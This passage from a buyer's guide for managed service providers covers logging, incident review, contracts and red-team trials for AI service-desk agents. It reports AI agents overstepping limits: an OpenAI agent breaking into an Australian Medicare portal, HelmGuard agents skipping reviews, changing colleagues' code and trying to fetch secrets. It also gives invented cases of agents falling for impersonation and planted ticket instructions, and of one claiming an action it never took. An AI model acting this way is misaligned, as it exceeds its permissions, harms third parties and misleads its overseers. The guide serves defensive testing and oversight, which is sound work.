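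Two earlier cases suggest how long to keep logs. Meta discovered the misuse of its recovery tool 44 days after it began, so a 30-day log would have lost the first two weeks. Clorox sued almost two years after the calls to its help desk. But EU data protection law doesn't let companies keep personal data longer than they need it, so an MSP can't store every conversation forever. It can keep the full text for some months and the facts about each action for longer. It also needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as anyone disputes an action.

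### Who can read the log, and who could change it

The evidence about a single reset is usually spread over several companies:

| Record | Usually held by | Also needed by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent to and from the model | Vendor, and the model provider for a limited time | MSP | The vendor keeps no copy, and the MSP has no contract with the provider |
| Tool calls and identity results | Vendor | MSP and customer | The MSP can view them on a dashboard but can't export them |
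| Tickets, approvals and telephone records | MSP | Customer | The customer sees only the closing note |
| Directory log | Customer | MSP and vendor | The customer deletes it before anyone compares it with the traces |

The MSP should be able to export each tenant's traces separately, in a format that other software can read rather than as dashboard screenshots. The MSP can then give a customer its own records without exposing anyone else's.

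*From Agent Traces to Trust* notes that the party reading a trace is often not the one that produced it. An agent vendor, for example, may hold the best evidence of its own product's mistake. The system descriptions that the survey reviewed didn't show that the systems could guarantee tamper-evident traces, in which a reader can detect later changes.

A common method is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. If r_i is the i-th record and H is the hash function, the chain is:

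h_i = H(r_i, h_{i−1})

Each fingerprint depends on all the earlier records, so anyone who alters the record of Friday's phone number change also changes every fingerprint after it. A vendor that controls the whole log could still alter the record and recompute the rest. To prevent this, the vendor can send the latest fingerprint to the MSP every day. Even then, the chain can't reveal an event that the harness never recorded.

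*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prototype of a tamper-evident log and concludes that developers can add one to their existing workflows with modest effort. However, Nian and colleagues counted 617 security findings across six prominent open-source projects, which suggests to them that many projects lack even the basic security that trustworthy records require.

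### What "we support OpenTelemetry" means

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common names and formats for the data that software reports about its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI could help an MSP combine traces from several products, but they aren't finished. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on software vendor TrueFoundry's blog, Wang (2026) reports that the conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they still had "Development" status and no official release. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* confirms the move.

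An April 2026 copy of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's version, the conversation number and the source of retrieved data. It also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, which could reveal that a fallback model handled a request. The fields for agents and tool calls don't cover how the requester proved their identity or who approved an action, so a vendor has to add fields for those itself.

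The default settings record much less. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should leave out instructions, messages and outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. The arguments and results of tool calls are opt-in too. A vendor could follow the conventions and record only that a tool named "reset_password" ran, but not on which account, which is less than the directory's own log would show. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference in the trace. It also encourages developers to write their own code to record tool calls that automatic recording misses.

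### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems, so they don't cover an ordinary service-desk agent. High-risk systems are certain AI systems in regulated products and systems used for listed purposes in eight areas. *High-risk AI systems*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, names biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement among the eight. The listed purposes don't include resetting office passwords or sorting tickets.

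A few agents come closer to the line:

- An MSP may serve a power company or a data centre. AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk if it is a safety component, and the European Commission gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Its draft guidelines distinguish such components from those used for cybersecurity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Act's 2026 amendment, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), also excludes AI used solely for non-safety user assistance or service efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that could lock control-room staff out of a power plant's systems might therefore be a harder case.
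- An agent may check a caller's voice or face. The extract in Statewatch's *Annex I* excludes biometric checks whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, but it lists emotion recognition as high-risk.
- An agent that rates technicians' performance, or assigns them work according to their past behaviour, could fall under employment.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires covered agents to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, so a vendor could conceivably comply without storing the arguments of every tool call.

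Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations using the system. An MSP that can't export the vendor's traces may control very few logs. The blog datenschutz notizen calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. An MSP whose agent isn't high-risk can't rely on that baseline and has to justify its own retention period.

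None of these duties applies yet. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

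### What to ask the vendor

A buyer can start by asking for a redacted trace of a real attack that the vendor's agent refused. The vendor has less reason to hide the attack because it failed. To comply, the vendor must have noticed the attack and recorded the refusal, and must be able to find, redact and export the trace.

A strong answer is a trace of the attack from the first message to the last, with each redaction marked. It names the component that refused and includes any tool call that component blocked. A screenshot of a polite refusal is a weak answer. "We've never had an attack" is also weak if the agent has served many customers for a year, because it probably means nobody has looked for one. A new vendor may truthfully have no example, but it can stage an attack in a test tenant while the buyer watches.

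| Next question | Strong answer | Weak answer | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who records what the agent did? | The tool, before and after each call | "The agent writes a summary" | Compare a month of traces with the directory's log |
| Can we see everything the model received? | The full input, with sources and versions | "We keep the chat history" | Put a harmless sentence in a test ticket and find it in the trace |
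| How do you establish why it acted? | From the inputs, the checks and repeated runs | "The model explains its reasoning" | Have the vendor rerun a saved request with one document removed |
| What do you remove from traces, and when? | Secrets, before storage, with a label in their place | "We anonymise everything" | Type a fake password into a test chat and search the logs for it |
| How long do you keep them, and can we stop deletion? | Separate periods for facts and full text, and a hold on request | "As long as the law requires" | Ask for a trace from the oldest day the vendor says it keeps |
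| Who can read, export or delete them? | Named roles, exports by tenant, and a record of each access | "Only authorised staff" | Export one test tenant's traces and look for another's data |
| How would we know if someone changed one? | A hash chain, with fingerprints sent to us daily | "Our logs are secure" | Alter a record in a copy of the log and run the vendor's check |

If the vendor can't export traces, the MSP may be able to collect some of the evidence itself by routing the agent's tool calls through a gateway, software that forwards each call and records its arguments and result. A gateway doesn't capture what the model read, so its records won't show why the agent made a decision, but they will show what the agent requested and when.

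## Questions about incidents, model changes and contract terms

Even with excellent logs, a vendor may learn little unless someone decides that an event is worth investigating, and that decision depends on what the vendor counts as an incident. A definition written for stolen data and crashed servers leaves out much of what can go wrong with an agent.

### What counts as an agent incident

An agent incident is any event in which an AI agent does something its rules forbid, tries to do it, or claims a security action that it never took. The definition applies even if nobody broke into a system, no data leaked and another safeguard prevented the harm. Here are four invented examples:

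| Event | Why a narrower definition leaves it out |
|---|---|
| A stranger persuades the agent to reset a password, and the owner notices before anyone logs in | Nobody broke into the vendor's systems, and the directory received a valid order |
| A note planted in a ticket leads the agent to close a genuine security alert | No data left the company |
| The model requests a reset for a stranger, but the tool refuses | Nothing changed (a near miss) |
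| The agent reports that it locked a stolen account but never called the tool | The agent did nothing at all |

A vendor could truthfully report "no breaches" after all four incidents if it uses "breach" only for intrusions into its own servers or for lost personal data. In the Clorox case, a help desk that had handed out passwords over the phone could say that it had not been hacked.

How a company labels an incident also affects how it responds. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning an AI system did something its users didn't intend. When its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI followed a traditional security procedure. The Next Web accepts that the distinction is real, because the break-in had security consequences for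 another company. But if a vendor classed a fooled agent as a model-quality problem, its security team and the customer might never hear about it.

Near misses are easy to ignore. In the opinion piece *Cyber security*, Miller says that when his company, HelmGuard, began monitoring its own agents, it found that they had skipped required reviews and changed colleagues' code. One had also tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but a safeguard stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, and Miller thinks nobody would have noticed them without the monitoring.

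A busy agent may produce hundreds of blocked requests a month, too many to investigate individually. The vendor can count them all and investigate only those that got past every check but the last, or that came by a new route.

The buyer should send this definition with the question "How many agent incidents did you record last quarter?" A strong answer gives a count for each type, including near misses. "We've had no breaches" is a weak answer because the question covers more than breaches. To check the count, the buyer can ask how many calls the reset tool refused in the same period. Suppose it refused 60 for lack of an identity proof, and the vendor reported no near misses. Some of those calls were probably honest mistakes, but the vendor should be able to explain how it decided that none was a near miss.

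### A good review, step by step

Suppose an agent may change an employee's login phone number if she has passed an identity check in the last ten minutes. After a software update, the tool stops checking the proof's age. Someone gets into an employee's old chat session, claims to have lost the phone and has the number changed. A good review of this invented case would go like this:

1. **Detection.** The employee complains on Tuesday, and the traces show that the first misuse happened the previous Thursday. The review records both times and the fact that the victim noticed before the vendor did. A model provider's monitoring can help but isn't enough. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation, but warns that it can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

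2. **Containment.** The vendor switches off phone number changes for every tenant but leaves ticket sorting on. It restores the old number, ends the attacker's sessions and suspends log deletion. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, written by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that companies should know which credentials an agent can reach and be able to revoke access to one system without stopping the rest.

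3. **Finding similar cases.** The vendor searches the logs for the fault rather than the attacker. Of 1,140 phone number changes since the update, 11 used an expired proof. Four employees confirm that they made the change themselves, which leaves seven affected accounts at three tenants. A search for the first attacker's network address might have found only one.

4. **Separating model failure from missing checks.** An engineer sends the tool a call with an expired proof, and the tool accepts it, so a check is missing. The engineer then reruns the saved conversation 20 times with dummy tools. The model's instructions tell it to ask for a new proof, but it requests the change anyway in nine runs. Both the model and the software failed, but the missing check is more urgent because it would have stopped the attack whatever the model did.

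5. **Fixing.** The vendor restores the expiry check and confirms that expired proofs now fail through every channel. It may also rewrite the model's instructions, but a drop from nine runs to two wouldn't justify leaving the check out.

6. **Adding the case to a regression test.** A regression test is a set of past failures that the vendor reruns after each change. The direct call with an expired proof goes into it and must fail every time. So do the conversation and several rewordings of it, for which the vendor tracks a failure rate. An honest request with a fresh proof goes in too, in case the fix blocks real employees.

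7. **Telling customers.** The vendor tells the three tenants which accounts changed, what it has done, what they should check and what it doesn't yet know. It should send a first warning on Tuesday, during containment, without waiting for the other steps.

The warning can look like an attack, since it may tell people to change their passwords. Exclaimer recommends agreeing on trusted channels in advance, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The advice is sensible, though Exclaimer sells email services. An MSP and a vendor could exchange contacts' names and telephone numbers when they sign the contract, then test them one night with a practice warning.

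The buyer should ask the vendor for one anonymised review that shows all seven steps. A policy document with the same headings is a weak substitute because it doesn't show that anyone has followed it. A new vendor that hasn't had a real incident can stage one and review that. The buyer should check step 3 especially, since a vendor can fix one customer's account convincingly without checking anyone else's.

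The buyer should also ask how long passed between the first misuse and its detection. "We respond within 15 minutes" is a weak answer because it counts only the time after the vendor notices the misuse. In the invented case, detection took five days.

Even a short detection time can mislead. A vendor that never searches its old logs will find only the incidents that somebody reports quickly, so its average may look better than a thorough vendor's that includes a six-month-old incident. The buyer should ask for the longest detection time as well as the median, and ask when the vendor last searched its old logs.

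### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

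The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. It read parts of internal files, listed others and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or credentials.

| Interval | Dates in Australia | Length |
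|---|---|---|
| First access to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email to first reading by Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| First reading to taking the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | About four days |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts 84 days from access to notice because it starts from 18 June, the US date of the access. Using Australian dates for both events gives 83 days.

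OpenAI attributed its delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also objected that OpenAI had emailed a public mailbox for security tips. His own government also contributed to the delay. The minister in charge, Katy Gallagher, acknowledged that staff checked the mailbox only once a day. The news reached the prime minister's office eight days after they read the email.

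At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the company's response "was not good enough". He explained that OpenAI had wanted more facts before contacting anyone but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. OpenAI deserves some credit for searching its old records and reporting what it found, because otherwise nobody could have calculated a detection time.

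OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment six days after the email. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", apparently for security reasons. Some delay in public disclosure makes sense, because it can help other attackers while a flaw is still open, but this doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the organisation with the flaw.

Australia's rules may change. On 10 November, Albanese accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, but the government didn't release its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Under one recommendation, the government would consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The recommendation creates no duty yet and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts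 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

Services Australia hadn't bought the agent, so it had no contract that required OpenAI to warn it. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that an audit the previous year found the agency also had no legal power to make outside companies share information about breaches involving its credentials. The agency itself took 50 days or more to notify the privacy regulator of 117 of its own 165 breaches. An MSP, by contrast, can write a notification deadline into the contract before it buys the agent.

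### When a change makes old tests out of date

An attack test measures one combination of model, instructions, tools and safeguards. If the vendor changes any of them, the old result may no longer apply, even if the product name stays the same.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model believes a story that its predecessor rejected | Attack tests and honest requests |
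| Edited instructions | A line meant to speed up service makes the agent less willing to question callers | The same tests |
| New tool or data source | The agent gains a new power, or strangers gain a new place to plant text | Direct tool calls, and planted instructions in the new source |
| Less human approval | Requests that technicians used to reject now go through | Every test in which a person stopped the attack |

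Removing a human approval step can raise an agent's attack success rate even if the model stays the same. Suppose 12 of 400 attacks led the agent to request an improper change, and a technician rejected 11 of them. The vendor would report an attack success rate of 0.25%. If it later removed the approval step, the rate would rise to 3%.

Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), which discusses consumer agents, similarly warns that a supplier's general right to update its service can give the supplier a lot of discretion over changes that matter to the customer. It suggests listing in the contract the changes that trigger notice, testing or approval, such as access to new data, a new third-party integration or the removal of a confirmation step. MSPs should apply the same list to their own changes, because rewriting a tenant's rules can also invalidate the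 vendor's tests.

Version pinning means fixing the agent to one dated version of a model. Without it, the vendor may request the model under a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer version overnight. Pinning gives the vendor time to test the replacement, but only until the provider retires the old version. Pinning the model doesn't freeze the vendor's own instructions and tools, so the buyer should ask which parts of the agent the vendor pins and who can change the rest.

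A retest after an update has to be large enough to support the vendor's claim. By the rule of three, confirming an attack success rate below 1% takes about 300 independent attempts with no successes. A short test can still catch a dramatic failure, so a vendor could run one before every release and save the full test for major changes.

A buyer also needs to know whether the vendor can return to the previous version if the new one fails, which engineers call a rollback. A strong answer includes how long the last rollback took and confirms that the old model is still available. "We can always roll back" is a weak answer if the vendor has never tried. A rollback won't undo changes the new version made to accounts or remove text it saved to shared memory. The buyer can ask for a rollback in a test tenant and check that it restores the old instructions and permissions as well as the old model.

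### What the law requires

The EU's NIS2 directive and its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) are already law. NIS2 covers many sectors and applies directly to MSPs, generally those of medium size or larger. DORA covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, which must pass many of its requirements on to their IT suppliers by contract. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before Parliament in late November 2026, with a further stage in the House of Lords due on 7 December, according to Business Quarter.

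| Rules | Who reports to the authorities | First report | Fuller report | Who else must hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | The MSP | Within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident | Within 72 hours, with a final report a month later | Where appropriate, customers whose service is likely to suffer |
| DORA | The financial firm | Within four hours of classing an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of the first report, with a final report a month later | Clients whose financial interests are affected |
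| UK Bill | The MSP, if it is in scope | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Customers the incident has probably harmed, after the full report |

ITPro's *How the Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill could impact MSPs* says the UK rules would cover MSPs with at least 50 employees and a turnover above €10 million, about 1,100 companies. Mondaq's *United Kingdom Proposes Changes In The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* says the UK doesn't require customer notification, but Business Quarter's account is more detailed and describes the Bill at a late stage. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* says many of the Bill's reforms will need secondary legislation before they take effect.

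An agent vendor might come under the UK rules indirectly. According to Mondaq, regulators could designate a supplier to an MSP as "critical" if an incident in its systems could cause significant disruption. The UK government also plans to require regulated companies to manage risks from their suppliers, possibly through contractual requirements. The European Commission has proposed amendments to NIS2, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), so an MSP should check the current text before copying a deadline into a contract.

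Many agent incidents will fall outside these laws' reporting duties, which apply to serious events. One improper password reset may fall well below the threshold. NIS2 recognises near misses but leaves reporting them voluntary. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a list of proposed amendments, shows that the Bill's definition of an incident included events capable of causing harm, but a stricter test applied to notification. Miller writes that a near miss like HelmGuard's would be "reported voluntarily, if at all".

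The UK government may go further. In October it said it would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). For now, an MSP that wants its vendor to report near misses has to ask for this in its contract.

### Terms to put in the contract

A vendor's honest answer during the sale may no longer be true a month later, so the buyer should write the most important answers into the contract. The periods below are starting points for negotiation, and a lawyer should check the wording.

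| Term | What the buyer could ask for | A workable compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | A warning within 24 hours of suspecting an agent incident that affects the buyer, and an update within 72 | Immediate notice of completed actions, and a monthly count of near misses |
| Log preservation | No deletion of relevant traces once either side disputes an action | The vendor exports those traces to the buyer and then deletes on schedule |
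| Right to test | Attack tests in a separate test tenant whenever the buyer wants | Two agreed periods a year, plus one after each major change |
| Change notice | 30 days' notice of changes to the model, instructions, tools or approval steps | Shorter notice for urgent security fixes, with an explanation the same day |
| Retest on change | Dated results before the new version reaches the buyer's tenants | Software checks for every release, and full attack tests for major ones |
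| Suspension | The buyer can switch off any tool at once, without penalty | The same right, with a duty to discuss the reason within a day |
| Liability | The vendor pays for losses caused by a missing check, an unannounced change or a late warning | A higher liability cap for those failures than for others |

Notice periods add up along the chain. If the model provider, the vendor and the MSP each take 72 hours to report an incident to the next company, the customer hears about it after nine days, or after three days if each takes 24 hours. The MSP could also let the vendor warn affected customers directly in an emergency, though customers would need to know in advance that the vendor might contact them.

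A suspension clause should cover what happens to actions the agent has already started and the conditions for switching a feature back on, as Legal 500 recommends. For the phone number tool in the invented review, the condition could be that expired proofs fail through every channel. Without an agreed condition, the vendor may restore the tool when it considers the problem fixed, even if the MSP disagrees.

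Liability terms need the most care because a vendor can promise more in a contract than it can pay. Suppose an MSP pays £100,000 a year for an agent, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If one flaw harms all 50 tenants, the MSP can recover at most £2,000 per tenant, even if it owes them more under its own contracts. Before signing, the MSP should compare the vendor's liability limit with the limits in its own contracts with tenants.

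Insurance may not cover the damage an agent causes. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the London disputes law firm Stewarts, explains that an operator's professional liability cover generally requires an alleged wrongful act. Showing that an agent misbehaved probably won't be enough unless the operator also failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or contain the damage. A contract that specifies the identity check, the retest and the notice period makes such a failure easier to prove. Stewarts also reports that some insurers have begun adding broad AI exclusions to general liability policies.

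Insurers also have to decide whether many agent actions count as one event or several. Suppose each of the 50 tenants loses £20,000, and the MSP must bear the first £25,000 of each event. If the insurer treats the losses as one event, it pays up to £975,000. If it treats them as 50 events, it pays nothing. An MSP should ask its insurer in advance how it would treat losses from a single flaw that affects every tenant.

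### What vendors will object to

A vendor's first objection will probably be confidentiality, since a full incident review may identify another customer or describe an attack that still works elsewhere. The vendor can remove names, replace exact times with intervals, describe the attack by type, and show the result on a screen under a confidentiality agreement. It shouldn't need to hide how long detection took or how many other accounts it checked. If the vendor can't anonymise any review, the buyer could ask an independent assessor to read one and confirm that it covers the seven steps.

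A small vendor can fairly object to the cost of testing. If 30 buyers each demand their own attack test after every update, the vendor may stop updating the product, which would leave everyone less secure. The vendor could instead pay an independent tester once per major release and share the results with all 30, while each buyer pays for any extra scenarios it wants. Buyers can also drop tests for harmless actions, since an agent that can only sort tickets doesn't need the same testing as one that can change the phone numbers used for login.

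The hardest objection to answer is that the vendor depends on its model provider, and may not be able to obtain 30 days' notice of a change, keep a retired version available or make the provider investigate. The industry group techUK (2026) makes a broader complaint: "Accountability is transferring to firms that were never structured to hold it." A small vendor can't guarantee the behaviour of a model it didn't train, and a contract that requires it to do so may simply bankrupt it after the first serious claim.

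But the vendor chose the model and controls the tools that turn its output into actions. It can promise to pin a version where the provider allows it, pass on any warning within a day, and switch off risky tools if the model changes before a retest. It can also accept liability for its own identity checks without guaranteeing that nobody will fool the model. If the vendor won't accept even these terms, the MSP could buy the agent for sorting tickets and leave account changes to its technicians.

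## Testing the vendor's answers before signing

A contract can make a vendor pay for a wrong answer, but by then a stranger may be logged in to a customer's payroll system. It is better to catch wrong answers before signing, which takes at least some evidence the vendor didn't prepare.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
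|---|---|---|
| A statement, such as "we test for prompt injection" | What the vendor is willing to put its name to | Whether anyone checked, or how often the agent fails |
| The vendor's summary of its tests | That somebody ran a test, and the headline rate | Which attacks and bad results the vendor left out |
| A full test report, with one row per attempt | How the vendor got the rate, and where failures cluster | Whether the vendor chose easy attacks or tested a different set-up |
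| An independent test | That someone outside the company got a similar result | How the agent behaves with the buyer's rules, tools and tickets |
| The buyer's own trial of the configuration it will buy | How that configuration handles the buyer's worst cases | Rare failures, attacks beyond the testers' skill, or next month's version |

The order isn't strict, because a skilled outside tester with three weeks will find things a service-desk manager won't find in an afternoon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the leading AI companies, also ranks audits by how much they can establish. At the lowest level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, so they can miss gaps between its documents and its practice. At the next level, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and can catch a company that reported only its good results.

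A buyer can apply that second step with little effort by picking 20 rows at random from the vendor's report and watching an engineer rerun them. Some results will differ because a model's answers vary. But if the report shows almost no failures and five of the 20 reruns fail, the report probably describes a different version of the product.

### Products prepared for the test

In 2015, three antivirus testing labs accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of sending them a different product from the one its customers used. Graham Cluley's *Revealed* quotes the labs' joint statement, which said that every version Qihoo submitted ran a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender, with Qihoo's own engine switched off. The labs said that users in Qihoo's main markets had Qihoo's engine on and Bitdefender's off, which would protect them considerably less. The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs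 out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) reports that the labs withdrew Qihoo's certifications for that year. Qihoo denied supplying a different version and pulled out of the labs' tests, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*.

The labs also found the test version on parts of Qihoo's website that appeared to be public, so a tester who downloaded the product there to avoid a specially prepared copy could still have got one.

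An agent is even easier to prepare for a demonstration, because the vendor usually hosts it and the buyer sees only a chat window. The vendor could use a stronger model that day, tighten a filter, disconnect a risky tool or have an employee approve each action. These differences don't have to be deliberate, because sales teams keep their own demonstration systems, which can drift from the live product.

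The buyer should therefore bring its own scenarios and keep a trace of each session, recording the model, the version of the instructions and the tools. It can ask one of the vendor's customers to read out the same fields from a recent trace. In the first week after signing, it can check those fields in its own tenant.

### A trial, step by step

The sizes below suit an MSP that can spare a tester for about two weeks.

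1. Get written permission. ServiceNow runs a testing programme that it calls "the only approved way" to test a customer's own system. The customer books through the support portal and receives an address to test, and the preparation can take a few weeks. The login service Auth0 wants seven days' notice, with the dates, scope, source addresses and tools, according to Auth0's *Submit a Penetration Test Request for Self-Service & Enterprise Subscription*. The permission should also cover the model provider. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of AI judges, left out commercial models partly because harmful test messages often led to account suspensions.
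2. Set up a test tenant with about 200 dummy employees, some of them administrators, and a second tenant beside it. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* points out that an agent that falls for a test attack in a live system will really send the email or change the record. The test agent needs its own memory and credentials, but its model, instructions, tools and approval steps should match what the buyer will get.
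3. Write down five or six forbidden outcomes, and decide which record will settle whether each one happened.
4. Send 60 plain requests for forbidden actions, then the same requests with 60 different false stories, as in the paired test for impersonation.
5. Give a person 15 attempts at each of 20 accounts. The tester can read the agent's answers, change approach, open new chats and switch channels. Each account counts once, as lost or held.
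6. Plant instructions in 60 tickets, some in the description and some in attachments or forwarded emails. A technician's account then asks the agent to process the tickets as usual.
7. Mix in 60 legitimate requests that resemble the attacks. These should include directors in a hurry who have passed the identity check, and fault reports that contain real commands in a log file.
8. Score from the systems. Record the state of the directory, the alert console and the outgoing mail before and after each trial, and leave the agent's replies until last. If possible, the scorer shouldn't know which vendor is which.

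| Forbidden outcome | The record that settles it |
|---|---|
| A password changes without proof of identity | The directory's log, next to the identity system's results |
| A login phone number changes without proof of identity | The employee's directory entry before and after |
| An ordinary account becomes an administrator | The list of administrators before and after |
| A genuine security alert closes | The alert's status in the monitoring tool |
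| One tenant's data reaches another | All outgoing text, searched for invented employee numbers that exist nowhere else |
| The agent reports an action that never happened | The closing note, next to the other records |

### How many trials are enough

The zero-failure bound used earlier for benchmark scores also determines how many trials to run. If the trials are independent, 59 without a failure support a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence, and 299 support a rate below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives the figure of 299. If the agent fails once, the 5% bound requires 93 trials and the 1% bound requires 473.

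It matters a great deal that the trials are independent. Suppose that one kind of false story in ten beats the agent every time and the others never do. A tester with 300 different stories would almost certainly hit one that works. A tester with only ten stories would have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of having none that works, and running each story thirty times wouldn't help. That tester would then report 300 clean trials and a failure rate below 1%, when the true rate is 10%.

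Real agents usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians handle this with the design effect, which shows how much to shrink the number of trials:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same result). For ten scenarios run thirty times each:

| ρ | 300 runs are worth about | A clean result supports a rate below |
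|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 trials | 1% |
| 0.1 | 77 trials | 4% |
| 0.5 | 19 trials | 14% |
| 1 | 10 trials | 26% |

Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the zero-failure formula gives only a rough answer. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), which analyses up to 40 runs of each task, adds that the usual error margins can be too narrow when there are few tasks. Repeated runs are still useful because an attack that works one time in ten will probably fail on a single run but has a 96% chance of working at least once in thirty. It makes sense to run every scenario once and then repeat those in which the attack nearly worked.

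An adaptive tester's attempts aren't independent, because each one builds on the last. Kaur therefore counts all the attempts on one account as a single trial, so 15 attempts on each of 20 accounts make 20 trials. If the agent resists every attempt, the result supports a failure rate below about 14% per account.

A campaign by a good tester can provide far more evidence than a canned message, even if 300 attempts seem to provide little. In Kaur's illustration, a tester would beat 90% of weak agents and only 10% of sound ones, so one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the agent is sound by nine. If the tester would beat 85% of sound agents too, a failed campaign multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

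To find out how good its testers are, a buyer needs what Kaur calls a positive control, a target known to be weak. The vendor could supply a copy of the agent with the identity check switched off. If the testers can't get a password changed on that copy, their failure against the real product is very weak evidence that the product is secure.

An MSP can't realistically run enough trials to detect small differences between vendors, so it should act only on large ones. By Kaur's calculation, it takes about 3,700 trials of each product to reliably tell a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which measured how much agents' scores on ordinary tasks vary from run to run, estimates that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine complete runs per agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36.

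### Two vendors, with invented figures

Here are invented results from the trial above for two vendors that had quoted scores on the same public benchmark.

| Measure | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked on the public benchmark | 99.2% | 96.5% |
| Plain requests that ended in a forbidden outcome | 1 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Requests with a false story | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Tickets with planted instructions | 7 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
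| Accounts lost to the adaptive tester | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Forbidden tool calls that the harness blocked | 0 | 43 |
| Legitimate requests completed | 58 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

Vendor A's failure rate on the benchmark is less than a quarter of Vendor B's. But in the trial, the adaptive tester gained access to eight accounts through Vendor A's agent and one through Vendor B's.

The blocked calls explain the reversal, since the benchmark had tested only the models. Vendor B's model was easier to fool, and it made 45 forbidden tool calls while Vendor A's made 25. But Vendor B's harness requires proof from the identity system before any account change, and it blocked 43 of the 45 calls. Vendor A had put its identity check in the model's instructions, so once an attacker fooled the model, no other check could stop the call.

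Vendor A's agent alone failed 17 of the 180 fixed scenarios, and Vendor B's alone failed one. If the agents were equally robust and the scenarios independent, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 trials. The difference on legitimate requests, four in 60, could easily be chance. If those rates held, Vendor B's agent would leave technicians to handle about 100 of every 1,000 legitimate requests and Vendor A's about 33, and the MSP should count that work when it compares prices.

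In both of Vendor B's failures, the agent was able to close a security alert because nothing checks its alert tool's actions. The MSP could buy the product with that tool switched off and switch it on only after the agent passes every alert scenario in a rerun.

### A version for an MSP without a red team

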